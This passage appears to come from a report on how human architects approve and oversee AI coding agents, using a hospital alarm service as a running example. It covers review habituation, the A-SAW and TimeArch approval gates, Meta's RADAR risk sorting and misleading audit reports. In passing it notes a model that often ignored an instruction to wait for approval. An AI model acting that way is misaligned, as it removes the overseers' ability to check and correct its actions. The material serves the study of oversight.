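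Requiring approval doesn't guarantee attention either. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The survey doesn't show why, and its data are self-reported. Respondents who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the types without looking closely, including destructive commands. That fits the idea that approvers do better when they have something specific to check.

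### A-SAW: two roles approve every draft

Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, describe an approval procedure that they built at a large software company. An agent drafts an architecture document under three restrictions:

- It may refer to existing components only by the names in a shared catalogue. If it needs a new component, it must propose a name and flag it.
- Where it lacks information, it must leave a visible "TODO" marker and not fill the gap with something plausible.
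- The draft takes effect only after two roles approve it. The architect responsible for the document checks the diagrams, names and reasons, and the chief architect or system owner checks that the design fits the wider architecture.

Before the human review starts, a language model checks for unregistered names and unfilled gaps. This check is less dependable than a conformance rule because it relies on the model following written instructions.

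For the alarm service, the catalogue would list the gateway, filter, router, notifier, staff list and log. A draft that mentions an "alert hub" would fail the check. If nobody had timed the wireless network, the draft should leave that figure blank, whereas a less restricted model might have written "four seconds". But a draft that connects the gateway directly to the notifier would pass, because both names are in the catalogue, so the two approvers would have to spot that mistake themselves.

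To test the procedure, Klatt and colleagues had the agent rewrite 13 existing documents from their source material. The median quality score rose from 67% to 89%, and the new documents were much more uniform than the company's older ones. A single language model scored the drafts before anyone had reviewed them, so the scores don't measure the effect of the approvals. That model was from the same family as the models that wrote the drafts, and its input showed which documents an agent had written. The test assessed only the documentation, so it didn't show whether the designs were sound or whether the agent could design something new.

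In the interviews, thirteen practitioners each generated a draft and reviewed it within half an hour. Nine found or suspected at least one error, and one draft described the wrong component. The four who found nothing all lacked both time and knowledge of the feature. Thirteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate, and nobody counted the errors they missed, but an approval from someone without time or knowledge is clearly weak evidence that a draft is correct. One participant estimated that reading, understanding and correcting a draft would take at least a day, although generating it took minutes.

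Another participant used to ask whether a solution would work in production and now checks "whether the arrow is correct", which is a shift from validation to verification. Two people could both approve the alarm service's fingerprint lock if they spent their time checking arrows.

Klatt and colleagues recommend concentrating review on whatever the agent had to infer. In the alarm service, reviewers would focus on the network delay and the nurses' habits more than on the list of components. The advice is sensible but rests on remarks by four of the participants. So A-SAW has been partly tested as a way to produce consistent documents, but its approval step is still a proposal.

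### TimeArch: a gate after each phase

A-SAW places its approvals at the end of a draft, while *TimeArch* (Waseem, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) spreads them over four phases of a project. The table shows what the architect might approve for the alarm service.

| Phase | What the architect approves |
|---|---|
| Requirement definition | The ten-second deadline, the 20-second rule and who may open an alarm |
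| Architecture design | The components, their connections and the location of the router, with reasons |
| Validation and assurance | The list of risks, such as a router failure during a shift, and the response to each |
| Delivery and evolution | The final design, and later changes that depart from it |

The project can leave a phase only when the required documents exist, the links between them are complete, and someone has resolved or accepted every serious objection from the checking agents. The architect must also approve. The tool then locks the phase and records any later decision to unlock it. This is more reliable than an instruction to wait, which Cervantes and colleagues' model often did not follow.

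Locking also helps when a requirement turns out to be wrong. If a nurse trying a mock-up in the third phase mentions that she hands her phone to a colleague, the team has to unlock the first phase. Everyone can then see from the record that the approvals since that phase depended on an incomplete requirement.

There is less evidence for TimeArch than for A-SAW. Members of the project team tried it on several example systems, including transport and sensor-monitoring systems and a mobile app. No outside architects took part, and nobody compared the results with those of an architect using an ordinary chatbot. Repeated runs on the same input sometimes gave different quality scores and risk ratings, so an architect who relied on the scores might approve a design after one run and reject it after another. Some checks were better at detecting missing documents than at assessing poor designs. Waseem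 and colleagues present these results as evidence that the process can run, not that it improves architectures.

Both procedures treat every decision alike. A decision about the log format needs the same signatures as one about the backup path, so a team still has to work out which decisions are worth the effort.

### Sorting changes by risk at Meta

Meta has tested sorting on a large scale, though for code changes rather than architecture. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that lets some changes go live without human review. To skip that review, a typical AI-written change must satisfy fixed rules, receive a low score from a model that predicts live incidents, and pass a review by a language model. Code that falls under financial reporting rules always goes to a person.

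A team can also stop reviewing some kinds of changes once automation has handled them reliably. Meta's coding agent follows standard instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions needs a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals before its changes can skip human review.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should do better whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then contain the remaining 40%, and the incident rate among flagged changes is higher than among the rest by a factor of:

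(60 / 10) / (40 / 90) = 13.5

A large gap would therefore exist even if the same people reviewed everything. The result is good evidence that a company can identify changes that are safe to approve without human review, but it doesn't show that automated reviewers catch more faults than people do.

A track record is also much more informative for decisions that recur often. Meta can observe thousands of similar changes in two months. The hospital will choose a backup path perhaps once in ten years, so it would learn almost nothing about that choice from sixty days without an incident.

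### Five decisions for the alarm service

The table sorts five decisions using the four questions about likelihood, cost, harm and detection. It is an untested illustration, and a hospital with different staff or equipment could reasonably sort the decisions differently.

| Decision | Architect | Reason | Evidence the reviewer should see | What would justify less oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
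| Log format | Out of the loop | Easy to change, and a program can detect a missing field | Any entries without a time, an alarm number or a recipient | Fewer spot checks, once the program has caught every field that someone removed on purpose |
| Screen layout | Out of the loop, but nurses test it | Easy to change, and a nurse soon notices a confusing screen | The screen on a real phone, with two alarms open at once | No new test for changes that leave the bed number and urgency where they were |
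| Message queue | On the loop | Harder to replace, but the team can state and test what it must do | Delays and lost alarms when six wards reconnect at once, and after a restart | Fewer checks by the architect after several versions have passed the same tests |
| Alarm timeout | In the loop, with clinical staff | Cheap to change, but a wrong value could injure patients unnoticed | Nurses' real response times, and a timed test on the live service | A range approved by clinical staff, and a daily test alarm |
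| Backup path | In the loop | Expensive to change, and nobody notices a fault until something else fails | What happened when someone disconnected the router and the network during an alarm | Lighter review of like-for-like repairs after regular successful drills, but not of a new path |

A decision that doesn't go to an architect can still be checked. A nurse can judge the screen better than an architect can, and the log is better checked by a program. That program needs to run from the first day, because if the log omits the recipients for a month, nobody can recover them.

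The message queue holds alarms while the next component is busy. The architect can set limits for it in advance, such as never dropping a critical alarm and meeting the ten-second deadline when every monitor reconnects. The agent can then choose and test a product. This matches InfoQ's advice to put architects on the loop for repeatable decisions with measurable thresholds for stepping in. If the agent proposed letting other components read alarms directly from the queue, the architect would need to approve the change because it could bypass the filter.

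Under the focus group's definition, the timeout would probably be grouped with the log format, because it is a single number with a written requirement behind it. But a wrong value could cause harm that nobody notices, so the decision belongs in the loop. It could move back to on the loop if clinical staff approved a range of, say, 15 to 25 seconds and the service rejected values outside it. Developers also ask for this kind of arrangement; when Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

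To check the backup path, the architect should ask to see a nurse receive an alarm while the main router is off. A green light showing that the standby router is switched on is not enough, because it doesn't show that alarms get through. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a similar problem in a healthcare platform that coding agents had built. Several monitors for its data backups checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that anyone could use the resulting backup.

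### Does approval become a bottleneck?

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if people must read every line, agents can work only as fast as those people read. This is partly why Monperrus calls mandatory human review of AI-written code "a dead end". At Meta, the average change more than doubled in size in a year while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer produced about three times as much code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Reviewers also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that among 400 people, the approval rate for agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience.

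This objection is strong against approving everything, but weaker against approving a few selected decisions. Suppose that agents make 200 changes a day to the hospital's software, and that the team's rules send 2% of them to the architect. She gets four a day, which take her an hour at 15 minutes each. If the agents become ten times faster and the share stays at 2%, she gets 40 a day and needs ten hours.

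The share would probably fall, because the hospital still has only one backup path no matter how fast the code is written. But a fast agent could keep proposing new backup paths. The team could then limit the number of proposals, as Meta does by capping how many changes each set of instructions can deploy per day. Waiting a day for approval also adds little delay when the new machines take weeks to arrive. Urgent repairs can't wait that long, so the architect could approve a fallback for them in advance, such as returning to the last working version.

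Selective approval creates a new weak point, because the architect never sees a decision that the sorting rules wrongly let through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using automated monitoring to direct people's limited attention to the cases that need judgment, while a named person makes the final decision. The architect should also approve the sorting rules and regularly review a random sample of the changes they let through.

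### Who answers for a very large system?

Selecting which decisions need an architect doesn't completely solve the problem of scale. The focus group doubted that one person could answer for a very large system and suggested, as one alternative, employing enough people to oversee it.

A hospital with enough staff can divide the responsibility among architects. In A-SAW's version, the architect who owns the affected part of the system also reviews its detailed design. If a hospital's software had 70 components, ten architects could own seven each and rely on tested interfaces instead of studying their colleagues' components.

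Some of the worst faults lie between components. In the earlier example, an agent silenced the bedside monitor as soon as the router accepted the alarm. The monitor's owner and the router's owner might each approve that change, because each component still works. Ten areas of ownership form 45 pairs, which is a lot of boundaries to watch. Conformance rules can reduce the number by forbidding most connections. The hospital can also make one person responsible for each promise that crosses the boundaries, such as a critical alarm reaching a nurse within ten seconds. That person would need the authority to stop a release, but not detailed knowledge of all 70 components.

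The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied suggests that this is possible on a small scale. Its operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't realistically read the code, but nothing reached the live system without her approval. Her main problem was misleading evidence. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If only 60 of 100 planned checks run and all 60 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 100%. The person who answers for the alarm deadline should therefore see how many planned tests ran as well as how many passed.
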